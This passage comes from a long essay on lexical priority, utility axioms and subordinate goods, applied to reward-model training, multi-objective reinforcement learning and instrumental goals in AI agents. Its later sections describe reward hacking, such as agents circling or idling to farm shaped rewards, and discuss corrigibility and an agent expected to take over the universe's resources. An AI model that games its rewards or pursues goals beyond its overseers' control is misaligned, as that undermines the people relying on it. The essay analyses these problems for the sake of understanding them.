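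Shakerinava and colleagues then turn to agents that act step by step in a Markov decision process. This is a model in which each action leads to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. They add the axiom of memorylessness, by which past events don't change how the agent ranks possible futures, unless an event ends the process. If an event e is safe and doesn't end the process, and τ is whatever follows it, the two utilities are:

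u₁(e, τ) = u₁(τ)

u₂(e, τ) = (1 + u₁(τ)) × r(e) + γ(e) × u₂(τ).

Here r(e) is the reward for the event and γ(e) is a positive multiplier, often a discount on the future. The factor 1 + u₁(τ) is the probability that everything afterwards is safe. An immediate reward of 10 therefore adds only 9 if there is a 10 per cent chance of a later disaster.

In one small planning example, an agent has four steps and runs a 10 per cent risk of disaster whenever it leaves a green, red or blue state. From the green state, the higher rewards are on the right, but the agent goes left because that is safer. From the red state, both directions are equally safe, so it goes right for the greater reward. The agent has to keep track of two quantities, the chance of avoiding disaster and the expected reward.

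A list that minimizes wrongdoing still differs from an absolute prohibition, such as Aquinas's rule about sin. If the first entry counts the lies an agent tells over its lifetime, the agent will tell one lie today to avoid telling two tomorrow.

### Ranking risks or limiting them

Many engineers instead maximize reward while keeping average risk or cost below a limit. Shakerinava and colleagues compare this method with two others for planning a route past a dangerous area. A planner who gives safety lexical priority avoids the area completely. One who adds a penalty for danger to the length of the route may cut through a corner of it, and so may one who sets a limit above zero.

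A limit differs in structure from lexical priority, although it sounds like a milder form of it. Suppose a company allows itself at most a 10 per cent chance of an accident. It can choose a bold plan or a cautious one, or stay idle and earn nothing.

| Plan | Chance of an accident | Average profit |
|---|---|---|
| Bold | 15% | 10 |
| Cautious | 0% | 4 |
| Coin toss between bold and idle | 7.5% | 5 |
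| Coin toss between cautious and idle | 0% | 2 |
| Bold with probability 2/3, otherwise cautious | 10% | 8 |

The company ranks the cautious plan above the bold one because the bold plan breaks the limit. But if each plan is instead combined with an equal chance of staying idle, both mixtures are within the limit, and the company prefers the one with the bold plan because it earns more. This reversal violates independence. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example and show that limits of this kind also violate continuity, so neither an ordinary utility function nor a lexical list can represent such limits.

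In the last row, the company does best to choose its plan partly at random, so that it takes exactly as much risk as it allows itself. Its best policy can also depend on where it starts, because the limit applies to its average risk, and taking less risk from one starting position lets it take more from another. By contrast, Shakerinava and colleagues prove that in a finite environment, agents with lexical rewards always have a policy that never randomizes and is best from every starting position.

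That proof assumes each entry in the list discounts the future. The safety model above doesn't discount disasters, so the proof doesn't cover it as it stands. When the number of steps is fixed, as in the planning example, an agent can still find a best policy by working backwards from the last step.

Blume and colleagues say that lexical lists can represent any preferences that depend on whether a constraint is met. This is true if the constraint applies to outcomes, such as avoiding ruin, because people can then rank lotteries by the probability that the outcome meets it. The company's limit applies to the lottery itself, so this reasoning doesn't cover it.

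### When a single reward is enough

The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the "reward hypothesis" that all goals and purposes amount to maximizing the expected total of a single number received over time. Bowling and colleagues studied what must be true of a person's goals for this to hold.

The four axioms are enough if the reward for each step may depend on everything that happened before it, because the reward can then be the change in utility that the step brings. Designers usually want a reward that depends only on the agent's latest experience, and for this Bowling and colleagues need a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. Under this axiom, putting the same experience before two possible futures multiplies the difference in value between them by a fixed factor, whatever the futures are. They prove that such a reward exists exactly when all five axioms hold.

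The fifth axiom excludes some ordinary preferences. Suppose someone has two free days and wants variety, so they prefer to exercise after a day of study and to study after a day of exercise. A reward that depends only on the day's activity can't express this, because it would have to be higher for exercise than for study in the first case and lower in the second. Including the previous day's activity in what the agent observes solves the problem.

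The same difficulty affects diminishing returns. Under V = 3√K + √H, with one unit of knowledge for each hour of study, the first hour adds 3 to V and the ninth only about 0.5. An agent can receive these amounts as rewards only if it, or whoever supplies the rewards, counts the hours. The agent may therefore need memory to live a balanced life, even when a single utility function represents that life.

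Lexical priority raises a different problem because it violates continuity, which a longer memory doesn't restore. Shakerinava and colleagues show that the reward must then be a list of numbers instead of a single number. They accept that lexical goals suit only cases where people can't trade one objective for another, and that such cases may be uncommon in practice.

### Writing subordination as a formula

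None of these theorems covers subordination, because they concern what people prefer, not which goods they pursue for the sake of other goods. Neither Thomists nor decision theorists have a standard way to write subordination as a utility function, so the formulas below are only one possible construction.

A utility function can easily represent something valued only as a means. Suppose Anna walks to the library only in order to read there. Her utility is 10L, where L is 1 if she reads and 0 if she doesn't, with no term for walking. If there is a 90 per cent chance that the library is open, and she has no other way to get there, the walk is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 to her. If she learns that the library is closed, the walk is worth nothing to her.

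The walk should not get its own term just because it is useful. The formula 10L + 2W counts its usefulness twice, and according to that formula Anna should go for a walk even when she knows the library is closed.

A subordinate end does need its own term, but an independent term may misrepresent how the higher good governs it. Take a golfer whose game is good only if he has met his duties to his family. Let D be 1 if he has met them and 0 if he hasn't, and let G be his hours of golf. One possible formula is:

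V = 10D + D√G.

When D is 0, the second term disappears and golf adds nothing. The values of the two goods no longer add, because the value of an hour of golf depends on D. A coin toss between four hours of golf with his duties met and no golf with them neglected averages 6. A toss between no golf with his duties met and four hours with them neglected averages 5, although the chances of each good are the same in both. The additive formula 10D + √G would average 6 for both tosses.

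The earlier case of the neglectful father and his proof suggests that this formula is too strict for some goods. A better formula for knowledge would reduce its value, but not to zero, when someone pursues it wrongly. The size of the reduction is a separate judgment, because it doesn't follow from the claim that knowledge is subordinate to a higher end.

The formula also protects the family less than it seems to. It satisfies all four axioms, so the golfer will accept some risk of failing his family in order to play. Four hours of golf with his duties met scores 12, and staying at home with them met scores 10, so he will play as long as the chance of failing his family is below one in six. Someone may therefore risk a higher good for a subordinate one, even if the subordinate good loses all its value when pursued wrongly.

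Replacing the formula with the list (D, D√G) would prevent this. The list has the same structure as the safety model of Shakerinava and colleagues, in which an immediate reward counts only if no disaster follows. But it brings back the crowding-out problem, since the golfer must then give up any amount of golf to make his family very slightly safer.

A deeper difficulty is that D records what happens but not why the golfer plays. Two people can fast in the same way, one for health and the other out of love for God, and on Aquinas's view their acts differ in kind. A utility function can distinguish them only if the description of each outcome includes the person's reasons. But if descriptions were that detailed, hardly any two choices would involve the same options, so almost any behaviour would fit some utility function.

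### The same choices for different reasons

Changes in how one thing leads to another can reveal some of these reasons. Suppose Ben also walks to the library, but enjoys the walk for its own sake too. His utility is 10L + W. Clara cares mainly about the walk, and reads at the end of it because she likes having a destination. Her utility is L + 10W.

| Situation | Anna | Ben | Clara |
|---|---|---|---|
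| Walking is the only way to the library | Walks | Walks | Walks |
| A free bus takes just as long | Indifferent | Walks | Walks |
| The library is closed | Indifferent | Walks | Walks |
| A library opens next door, and there is time only to read or to walk | Reads | Reads | Walks |

Anna, Ben and Clara behave the same way on ordinary days. Anna starts to behave differently from Ben when the bus is free, because she no longer needs the walk. The difference between Ben and Clara shows only with the new library, when reading and walking no longer go together.

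Psychologists use the same method with animals. In one kind of experiment Abel and Ho describe, a rat learns to find water in a maze, then the experimenters move the water. If the rat has had only a little training and stops going to the old place, they take this as evidence that it was pursuing a goal and not just following a habit.

A utility function can't always show whether one good is subordinate to another. Ben's formula would also fit someone who values reading and walking separately, without thinking of one as being for the sake of the other. Like Ben, that person would walk to the library on ordinary days, ignore the bus and choose the library next door. Subordination affects choices only if it changes what walking is worth, as the golfer's duties change what golf is worth.

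Decision theorists argue that if no utility function represents a person's choices, that person can accept combinations of bets that are bound to lose. Koons replies by using his distinction between representing choices and explaining what makes them rational. He thinks the argument shows at most that people need some consistent weighting, not that reason prescribes a particular one or that the numbers make a choice reasonable. The new natural law theorists can accept the argument, because they already let people adopt personal rankings.

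Koons concedes slightly too much to the decision theorists. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A might pay a small fee for each swap and end up where they began, but poorer. This never happens to someone who ranks goods lexically, because every swap they accept moves them up a single consistent order. No ordinary utility function represents that order, yet it protects them from the loss. So the argument from sure losses supports transitivity much better than it supports continuity.

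Koons's distinction also applies to the library example. The formula 10L + W correctly predicts that Ben will walk even when the bus is free, but W's coefficient of 1 only represents his preference for walking over taking the bus. His reason for walking is that he enjoys it, and he had that reason before anyone wrote the formula.

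## Weighted and lexical rewards in trained AI systems

Ben's formula, 10L + W, is short because he cares about only two things. Nobody can write such a formula for a good answer to a question, which should be true, clear and no longer than necessary. Developers of language models, the AI systems that produce text, therefore often ask people to compare answers, then train a second system, called a reward model, to predict their choices. Its scores serve as the reward.

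### From comparisons to a single score

Many reward models use a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LEMUR*, apply it to simulated robots, with stretches of behaviour in place of answers. If r is the score of an answer, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

P = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)).

Training repeats three steps:

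1. A person sees A and B and picks one.
2. The reward model scores both answers, and the formula turns the scores into a probability. If the scores are 2 and 1, for example, the person should pick the higher-scoring answer 73 per cent of the time.
3. An algorithm adjusts the reward model so that the choices people actually made become more probable.

The formula uses only the gap between the two scores, so every quality of an answer must be measured in the same points. Suppose being correct adds 4 points. A correct answer then beats an equally well-written wrong one 98 per cent of the time. But if better style adds 5 points to the wrong answer, the wrong answer wins 73 per cent of the time. Someone who put correctness lexically first would choose the correct answer every time. The formula could predict that with certainty only if the gap between the scores were infinite.

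A reward model may learn trade-offs that people did not intend. *CONCUR* (2026) cites several findings that reward models can favour longer or more confident answers regardless of quality.

A single score also doesn't show why a choice was close. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) discusses a runaway trolley that can spare either a thousand people or the chooser's mother. Someone who wants both to save as many people as possible and to protect their family may be unable to decide. The same person may have no view on whether the trolley should spare an old sandwich or a plastic bag. If they must choose and pick each option half the time, the formula gives the two options equal scores in both cases, even though the person agonised over the first choice and didn't care about the second.

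Some priorities don't show up in comparisons of single cases. A person may want the trolleys, taken together, not to harm one group much more often than others. The group that a particular trolley should spare then depends on what happens in all the other cases. Flanigan and Si prove that comparisons of single cases can't reveal the strongest priorities of this kind, even to a researcher who suspects that people have them.

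### The case for weights

Developers who have a separate reward for each quality usually add them up. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) gives the standard formula for n rewards:

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ.

If a reward gives correctness a weight of 5 and conciseness a weight of 1, a gain of 0.5 in conciseness offsets a loss of 0.1 in correctness. These weights are visible and easy to change, unlike the trade-offs inside a single reward model.

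Training for one quality can damage another. *Never Stop Thinking* (2026) describes agents that respond while input is still arriving. Training on pairs in which the quieter answer always won made the agents terser but cut their success at multi-step reasoning by nearly a third. A reward that depended on the type of question improved all four measured qualities. The problem was therefore that the training preferred brevity without exception, and a single number could still express a better preference.

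Choosing the weights is the harder problem. Adikari and colleagues train a separate reward model for each of several teachers with conflicting preferences, then train many policies, each with different weights on the teachers, rather than settling on one set of weights. They aim for a set of Pareto-optimal policies, meaning that none can do better by one teacher without doing worse by another. Each person affected can then pick the policy that suits them best.

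*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) describes a similar method for allocating donated livers. Sharing organs over longer distances gives the sickest patients fairer access but takes more time and can damage the organs. Researchers simulated hundreds of allocation rules and recorded deaths, transport distances and differences in access between regions. They eliminated any rule that was worse than another in some respect and better in none, and left the choice among the rest to policymakers.

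This is the best case for weights, because people can see what each option gives up before they choose. But weighted sums can miss good compromises. Suppose three policies score (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10) on two objectives. Whatever the weights, one of the extreme policies gets a weighted average of at least 5, while the balanced policy gets 4. A coin toss between the extremes would also average 5 on each objective, but anyone who needs some of both every time would prefer the balanced policy.

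### Lexical training and its tolerances

Developers who already know their priorities may not want a menu of compromises. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LPPG-RL*, object that searching through many sets of weights is then wasteful and doesn't guarantee that the higher priorities are met. They trace the lexical alternative to Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári, who studied it in 1998. In 2022 Skalse, Hammond, Griffin and Abate developed a general framework for it, which works as follows:

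1. Find the best achievable score on the most important objective.
2. Keep every policy that comes within a small tolerance, ε, of that score.
3. Among those policies, find the best score on the next objective, again keep every policy within a tolerance, and continue down the list.

Suppose a developer cares first about correctness and then about conciseness, and has three policies to choose from.

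| Policy | Correct answers | Conciseness score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 20 |
| B | 79% | 60 |
| C | 78% | 90 |

With no tolerance, the developer has to choose A. With a tolerance of one percentage point, A and B both remain, and B wins on conciseness. With a tolerance of two points, C wins.

Without a tolerance, conciseness would almost never matter, because exact ties in correctness are rare. In the same way, golf almost never mattered when life came lexically first. A tolerance also allows for imprecise measurement, since a gap of one point on a test of 1,000 questions could easily be due to chance.

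But with a tolerance, the choice between two policies can depend on whether a third is available. Suppose the tolerance is one point and policy A becomes unavailable. The best remaining score for correctness is 79 per cent, so C now qualifies and beats B on conciseness. The developer switches from B to C because they lost an option they weren't going to choose. Someone who follows a fixed utility function or a strict lexical list would never switch for this reason.

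Small losses in the main objective can also add up. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025) plans routes by finding the best action at each step for the main objective, keeping every action within a small margin ε of it, and using the next objective to choose among them. If safety is the main objective, a traveller who gives up a little of it at each of a hundred steps may give up a lot over the whole journey.

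Large AI systems have too many possible policies to list, so training makes many small changes to a system's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour. Each objective has a gradient, the direction of change that improves it fastest. Qiu and colleagues use these gradients to improve a lower-ranked objective without making a higher-ranked one worse.

In a system with two parameters, the gradient of the main objective might be (1, 0) and that of the secondary objective (−1, 1). Following the secondary gradient would reduce the first parameter, which harms the main objective. The method removes the harmful component and leaves (0, 1). A small enough step in that direction improves the secondary objective and leaves the main one almost unchanged.

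If the secondary gradient were (−1, 0), nothing would remain and training would stall. At each update, Qiu and colleagues therefore choose at random how far down the list of objectives to go. If they find no safe direction for the chosen objective, they move to the one above it. They set the tolerance to zero by default, because earlier methods needed thresholds that developers had to tune repeatedly to the scale of each reward.

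The researchers tested the new lexical method on an agent moving around a square map with an obstacle in the middle. Its priorities were to stay on the map, avoid the obstacle and reach a green goal, in that order. Two earlier lexical methods scored higher on reaching the goal but failed to avoid the obstacle, whereas the new method completed all three tasks. When the researchers added a red goal, the agent tended to go round one side of the obstacle if the green goal had priority and round the other if the red goal did. This is good evidence that the method follows the order it is given, though only in a very simple world.

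### A language model that learns from experts in order

In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation*, Jang, Campos and Qi (2026) apply lexical priorities to a language model with about 30 billion parameters. They first train copies of the model as experts, each for a particular quality. Another copy, the student, then solves mathematics problems and learns to imitate the experts' probabilities for each next token (piece of text) in its own answers.

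In the experiment with two experts, a correct final answer ranks first, then the quality of the reasoning, then conciseness. One expert teaches correctness and reasoning, and the other teaches conciseness. With four experts, the order is a correct answer, correct reasoning, verification, efficiency and conciseness.

The method has two parts. Routing decides which expert corrects an answer. It checks the answer against the objectives in order and sends it to the expert for the first one it fails. A wrong answer therefore never goes to the conciseness expert, however long it is. If an answer passes every check, the student is trained to imitate itself, so that answer doesn't change it.

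An expert's correction makes some tokens more likely and others less likely. If it works against the correction a higher-priority expert would make, **projection** removes the conflicting part, much as Qiu and colleagues do with gradients.

Jang and colleagues tested the student on problems from three mathematics competitions, with 50 answers to each problem. They report how much of the experts' improvement the student keeps, where 0 per cent is the level of the starting model and 100 per cent that of the best expert. Results for two experts were as follows:

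| Model | Correct answers | Accuracy gain kept | Reasoning gain kept | Conciseness gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 71.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reasoning expert | 74.4% | 100% | 100% | 39.2% |
| Weighted sum, 1:1:1 | 55.9% | −457.9% | −154.4% | 355.8% |
| Weighted sum, 25:1:1 | 70.0% | −31.5% | −2.4% | 90.5% |
| Sum that counts only if the answer is correct | 73.4% | 70.0% | 40.2% | 49.1% |
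| Average of the experts' parameters, 2:1 | 73.5% | 72.7% | 84.3% | 44.4% |
| Lexical method | 74.5% | 102.9% | 103.3% | 46.9% |

The lexical student matched the reasoning expert and kept 46.9 per cent of the gain in conciseness. But the reasoning expert already had 39.2 per cent of that gain, so most of the student's conciseness may have come from imitating that expert. Projection applied to only 0.6 per cent of the answers. With two experts, projection can apply only when an answer goes to the conciseness expert, so that expert contributed very little to the student's training.

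With four experts, the student kept 90.6 per cent of the accuracy gain and 88.6 per cent of the gain in correct reasoning. The best rival methods kept 57.1 and 63.5 per cent. The difference in accuracy itself was smaller, with 74.8 per cent of answers correct against the best rival's 73.4. Projection mattered much more here. Without it, the student kept only 54.0 per cent of the accuracy gain.

As a result, the student did poorly on the lower priorities, keeping 28.0 per cent of the conciseness gain and ending slightly below the starting model on verification and efficiency. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that strict routing can leave the experts at the end of the list largely unused. This is the crowding-out problem again, since training never reaches the lower objectives if there is always a more important error to correct.

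Results also vary between training runs. Jang and colleagues repeated the two-expert experiment three times, changing only the order of the training data, and the student kept 89, 103 and 120 per cent of the accuracy gain. They ran the four-expert experiment only once. They call the method a local heuristic and don't claim that it finds the best policy under the lexical order, because projection works one token at a time and may leave some conflicts unresolved.

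### Whether steeper weights would do as well

In the experiment, training with weighted sums made the model less accurate, but a higher weight on correctness reduced the drop. With equal weights, the model cut its average answer from about 16,300 tokens to 6,200 and got many more problems wrong. Accuracy was 55.9 per cent with equal weights, 60.7 with a weight of 5 on correctness and 70.0 with a weight of 25. That was still slightly below the model's starting accuracy, but the trend suggests that an even higher weight might have fixed this.

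The comparison also reflects a difference in the rewards, not just the difference between weights and lexical priority. The weighted sums rewarded short answers even when they were wrong, whereas the conciseness expert had earned a reward only for correct ones. When Jang and colleagues made the whole sum depend on correctness, equal weights were enough to raise accuracy to 73.4 per cent.

That reward is a single number with this formula:

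R = C × (1 + Q + S)/3.

C is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't, Q is the quality of the reasoning, and S is conciseness, which ranges from 0.5 to 1. A correct answer scores at least 0.5 and a wrong one scores 0, so better style can't make up for a wrong answer.

Under uncertainty, style can still make up for a lower chance of being correct. A policy that is right 80 per cent of the time, with an average score of 0.7 when right, has an expected reward of 0.56. One that is right 70 per cent of the time, with an average of 0.9, has an expected reward of 0.63 and so ranks higher. The earlier formula 10a + b failed in the same way, ranking every certain outcome correctly but some gambles wrongly.

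### A lexical reward in name only

*EvoIdeator* (2026) trains a small language model to propose scientific research, using a reward the paper calls lexicographic. Another model checks each proposal against nine criteria. Five are primary, including feasibility and a sound method, and four are secondary, including good writing and the right length. If a proposal meets at least four primary criteria, the reward is the number of primary criteria it meets. Otherwise, the reward is the total number of criteria it meets.

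A simple formula would give a true lexical order. With p primary and s secondary criteria met, 5p + s always puts the primary criteria first, because s is never more than 4. The two rewards rank these proposals differently:

| Proposal | Primary criteria met | Secondary criteria met | EvoIdeator reward | 5p + s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polished but flawed | 3 | 4 | 7 | 19 |
| Meets every criterion | 5 | 4 | 5 | 29 |
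| Sound but badly presented | 4 | 0 | 4 | 20 |

The EvoIdeator reward is highest for a proposal that fails two of the five primary criteria, and a perfect proposal scores two points less. Because meeting more criteria can lower the score, the reward is neither lexical nor a sensible weighted sum.

Training still improved the model on all five primary criteria after one round of feedback, probably because the flaw seldom mattered early on. Judging by how often the trained model met each primary criterion in the final tests, at most about 15 per cent of its first drafts can have met four. Most drafts would therefore have earned one point for every criterion they met, which is a weighted sum with equal weights. The trained model scored higher on innovation than the model it started from, and only its control of length got worse, although *EvoIdeator* treats weaker results on both as an expected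 consequence of putting rigour first.

### Chang's objection

Weighted and lexical rewards both assume that of any two options, one is better or they are equally good. In an interview, Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026), the philosopher Ruth Chang says that this assumption may hold for lengths and weights but not for values.

In *The possibility of parity*, Chang (2002) argues for a fourth relation, being "on a par". One of her examples is a choice between careers in accounting and skydiving. As with Raz's lawyer and clarinettist, slightly improving one career doesn't settle the choice. Shea would call such options incomparable, but Chang thinks people can compare them and find them on a par.

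In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang argues that machines that make choices for people should recognise these hard choices. She says that when options are incomparable, or when someone doesn't know which is better, nothing about the options rules out flipping a coin, but when they are on a par, she thinks how they compare never justifies a coin toss. That seems too strict for small choices. Wang gives the example of choosing between a holiday in Lisbon and one in Barcelona, where picking arbitrarily seems appropriate even if neither city is better and they aren't equally good.

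Chang proposes that AI systems identify hard choices and bring people in. *The Parity Model*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law, gives the example of a hiring system that compares job candidates and alerts the hiring committee when two are on a par. The committee then decides which values matter most in that case, and its decision shapes how the system chooses in future. At the time of that account, the project was a one-year effort using simplified models.

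Wang agrees that current AI systems can't identify hard choices but criticises Chang for not saying which kinds of AI she means or what goes wrong when they miss such choices. Wang then explains why the usual methods fail. A weighted sum always yields a winner or a tie. Pareto methods leave several options but don't show which of the remaining choices are hard. For example, preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake can both be Pareto-optimal, since each offers something the other lacks, yet nobody finds that choice difficult.

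Lexical priority, like a weighted reward, leaves no hard choices. Adding a tolerance doesn't change this, because the system then treats a small difference on the main objective as a tie and lets the next objective decide, whereas a system that recognised parity would stop and ask.

Wang suggests using several reward models with slightly different weights. The system chooses an option if every model ranks it first, and otherwise the choice is hard. The earlier set of formulas wK + H, which gave different answers about whether three units of health make up for one of knowledge, works in the same way. Wang's proposal seems the most practical response to Chang's objection, because developers could build it from ordinary weighted rewards. They would still have to decide which weights are reasonable, and Wang hasn't tested the idea.

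Asking people isn't always possible. A self-driving car, for example, can't hand control to its passenger at every difficult moment. It is also difficult to learn from people which choices are hard. Someone who picks Lisbon may prefer it, may have picked at random or may have formed a preference by thinking it over, and Wang doubts that most people could reliably say which. But Flanigan and Si found in simulations that a system can learn a person's priorities much faster if the person can report being undecided, even without saying whether they are torn or don't care.

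### From qualities of answers to moral goods

These experiments rank correct answers above short ones, or staying on a map above reaching a goal, but none of them compares moral goods. Their most useful lesson for ethics is that a strict order can leave the lowest-ranked objectives neglected, even when the objectives are as modest as clear reasoning and brevity.

Correctness and conciseness are also related differently from knowledge and health. Jang and colleagues put correctness first because good presentation can't make up for a wrong answer. Conciseness is worth little in a wrong answer, just as golf was worth nothing to the golfer who had neglected his family. But health is still worth having for someone who knows very little. So a method that works well for answers may suit goods whose value depends on a higher good, but not goods that are each worth having alone.

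Reward models could be trained on human comparisons of lives or policies instead of answers, but their scores would show at most what people prefer. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that developers shouldn't treat preferences as the basis of value. Traditional Thomists would agree, since they think people can prefer a lower good when they ought to prefer a higher one.

Lexical training is even weaker evidence of which good is higher, because the researchers choose the order before training begins. When Qiu and colleagues swapped the order of the red and green goals, their method still worked.

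## Goals held for the sake of other goals in artificial agents

To book a trip, an AI agent has to search for flights, compare prices and fill in forms. Like people, artificial agents therefore have goals that serve other goals. Whether this resembles subordination depends on whether the lower goal has any worth of its own and what happens to it when it stops serving the higher one.

### Worth that comes only from what follows

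In reinforcement learning, the reward is what an agent receives at a particular step. The value of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from that state onwards, usually with later rewards discounted. A value function assigns a value to every state.

Suppose a robot starts in a hall, from which it can step to a doorway. From the doorway it can step into a workshop or back into the hall. Entering the workshop earns 10 points and ends the task. Nothing else earns points, and each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9. The doorway has a value of 10 because the robot can earn 10 points on its next step. The hall is one step further away, so its value is 0.9 × 10 = 9.

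The doorway has value only because of the workshop, so in the terms used for human goods it is a mere means. If someone locks the workshop, the doorway is worth nothing, just as Anna's walk was worth nothing once the library had closed. Arbital's *Terminal versus instrumental goals / values / preferences* warns against adding up such values, because the sum may count the same good twice. For example, the hall and the doorway have values of 9 and 10, but the robot can never earn 19 points.

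A robot that learns by trial and error has only estimates of these values. After someone locks the workshop, it may keep walking to the doorway until enough wasted trips lower its estimate of the doorway's value. The robot makes these trips only because its estimate is out of date, but an observer might think the doorway had become an end for it.

### A bonus that leaves the goal alone

Learning is slow when only the last step is rewarded, so designers often add bonuses for progress, a practice called reward shaping. If the robot gets 3 points whenever it enters the doorway, the direct route to the workshop is worth 3 + 0.9 × 10 = 12. But walking back and forth between the hall and the doorway forever is worth 3/(1 − 0.81), or about 15.8, so the best policy is now never to enter the workshop.

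Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) showed how to avoid this in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds this bonus to every step from a state s to a state s′:

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount, here 0.9. Let the doorway have a potential of 10 and the other places a potential of 0. Entering the doorway from the hall then earns 0.9 × 10 = 9 points, and leaving it in either direction costs 10.

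| Plan | No bonus | 3 points for each visit to the doorway | Potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight to the workshop | 9 | 12 | 9 |
| Walk back and forth for ever | 0 | 15.8 | 0 |
| Stay in the hall | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The method works because the bonuses cancel. Whatever potential a step adds on entering a state, the next step takes away, and the discount makes the two amounts match exactly. If b₀, b₁, b₂ and so on are the bonuses along a route that starts at s₀, then

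b₀ + γb₁ + γ²b₂ + … = −Φ(s₀),

as long as the final state has a potential of 0 or the route never ends. Every plan from the same starting point therefore gains or loses the same amount, and the best plan stays the best.

Ng and his co-authors also proved a converse, that without further assumptions about the environment, any other kind of added bonus may make a worse policy score highest. The course notes *Reward Shaping* credit Porteus with an earlier result, from 1975, that is similar to the positive one.

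Wiewiora shows in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner that receives potential-based bonuses updates its estimates in the same way as one that receives none but starts with the potentials built into its first estimates. The bonus is therefore a hint about where the reward lies, which can make a means easier to find without making it an end.

The best-known failure of ordinary bonuses involves a simulated bicycle. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Randløv and Alstrøm gave an agent two tasks, balancing the bicycle and riding it to a particular place. They rewarded the agent for getting closer to that place, and it learned to ride in circles.

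The bicycle can earn points by circling if it is rewarded for getting closer to the goal but not penalised for moving away. Suppose each lap takes it from 100 metres away to 60 metres away and back. At a point per metre, it earns 40 points a lap without ever arriving. If the potential is minus the distance to the goal, the bicycle loses those 40 points on the outward half of the lap, apart from the effect of discounting. Ng and colleagues traced several well-known failures of shaping to bonuses that weren't based on a potential.

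### Learning the means as if it were the end

Designers who write a reward by hand can use potentials. A reward model learned from people's choices gives designers less control, because people choose things partly for what they lead to. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who picks vegetables over ice cream while her AI assistant watches. She would make the same choice whether she likes vegetables or eats them only for her health, but the assistant should cook vegetables more often in the first case and look for healthier ice cream in the second.

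Common training methods assume that people compare options only by the rewards within each one. If people also consider what each option leads to, the reward model can learn a mixture of reward and value. Marklund and colleagues use a three-state environment to show that even a small amount of value in this mixture can ruin the result.

Suppose an agent waits for 18 steps on average, prepares for one step and loses 1 point, succeeds for one step and gains 21 points, then goes back to waiting. It can also stay in preparation for any number of steps. A full cycle takes 20 steps on average and earns 20 points, or 1 point per step. Value here means expected reward above that average, compared with waiting.

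| State | True reward | Value | 85% reward, 15% value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Preparation | −1 | 18 | 1.85 |
| Success | 21 | 20 | 20.85 |

Under the mixed reward, the full cycle earns (1.85 + 20.85)/20, or about 1.14 per step, while staying in preparation earns 1.85 per step. The agent therefore prepares forever and never succeeds. Under the true reward, it loses a point at every step, the worst possible result. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed share of value in the mixture, however small, has this effect if the reward for success is large enough and success takes long enough to repeat.

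In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent has to use a ladder on the way to a key. Researchers trained an agent on a learned reward that rose as the agent climbed, and the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely. Finishing the level would have ended the game and stopped the reward.

### Wentworth and Lorell's restaurant

Language-model agents usually get their goals in words and form subgoals as they work. In *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing Than Terminal Goals*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) argue that subgoals have a safer structure than final goals. They call a goal terminal if an agent wants it for its own sake, and instrumental if the agent wants it only as a means to something else.

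If somebody's only terminal goal is to bake a cake, it doesn't matter to them whether the oven melts afterwards. But if they need cocoa powder for the cake, they mustn't wreck the oven while getting it. Getting the cocoa powder is an instrumental goal, and it has unstated limits because it must not spoil the other things the cake requires.

A restaurant adds more of these limits. A chef who bakes the cake for the sake of the restaurant's success doesn't know what customers will order tomorrow, and so avoids wasting ingredients or breaking tools. The chef also puts the eggs back where the other chefs expect to find them, because they need eggs too. Wentworth and Lorell think this behavior resembles corrigibility, the disposition of an AI system to accept correction and not to undermine the people in charge of it. It also resembles McInerny's rule that the higher good governs both whether and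 how people pursue the lower one.

They then propose an agent with no terminal goals. Many different goals require the same few things, such as clean plates, counter space and money. They hope that an agent that avoided interfering with anyone's access to such things would not obstruct most people's goals, whatever those goals were.

The argument about the restaurant is good, but the proposal doesn't follow from it. In a reply to the post, Max Harms points out that the chefs cooperate because they all work for the same restaurant. He doesn't see why the proposed agent would respect anyone with different ends, and he expects it to convert the universe into batteries, computers and robots. The defence in the discussion is that the agent would build these only where doing so didn't obstruct other plans, and would let others use them. That depends on how far different goals share the same requirements.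 Another commenter observed that a chef's habits do little to keep a kitchen liveable for creatures with different needs, such as cockroaches.

Another difficulty is that a head chef may close the restaurant for renovation, which frustrates every other chef's work for months but still serves the restaurant. In a war, each side's subgoals include stopping the other side from achieving its own. Harms adds that whatever pursues the higher goal must be able to stop or modify the pursuit of the lower one, so the restaurant needs something like an owner.

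One commenter pictured goals as points joined by arrows and noted that if no goal is terminal, the arrows must form a circle. Aristotle and Aquinas rejected such a circle because it gives no one a reason to start acting. An artificial agent could still run on one, since its designers can make it act without a reason. But the chef's subgoal was friendly because it served the restaurant's success, and an agent without a higher end has nothing to limit its goals in that way.

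### Whether agents let go of a subgoal

If a subgoal is only a means, an agent should drop it once it is no longer needed. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested this with four language models that managed a simulated investment fund. The main goal was to cut the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. The agent had instructions to pursue profit first, as a temporary step, until the fund reached a set target. The agent then had ten trading quarters to return to the main goal.

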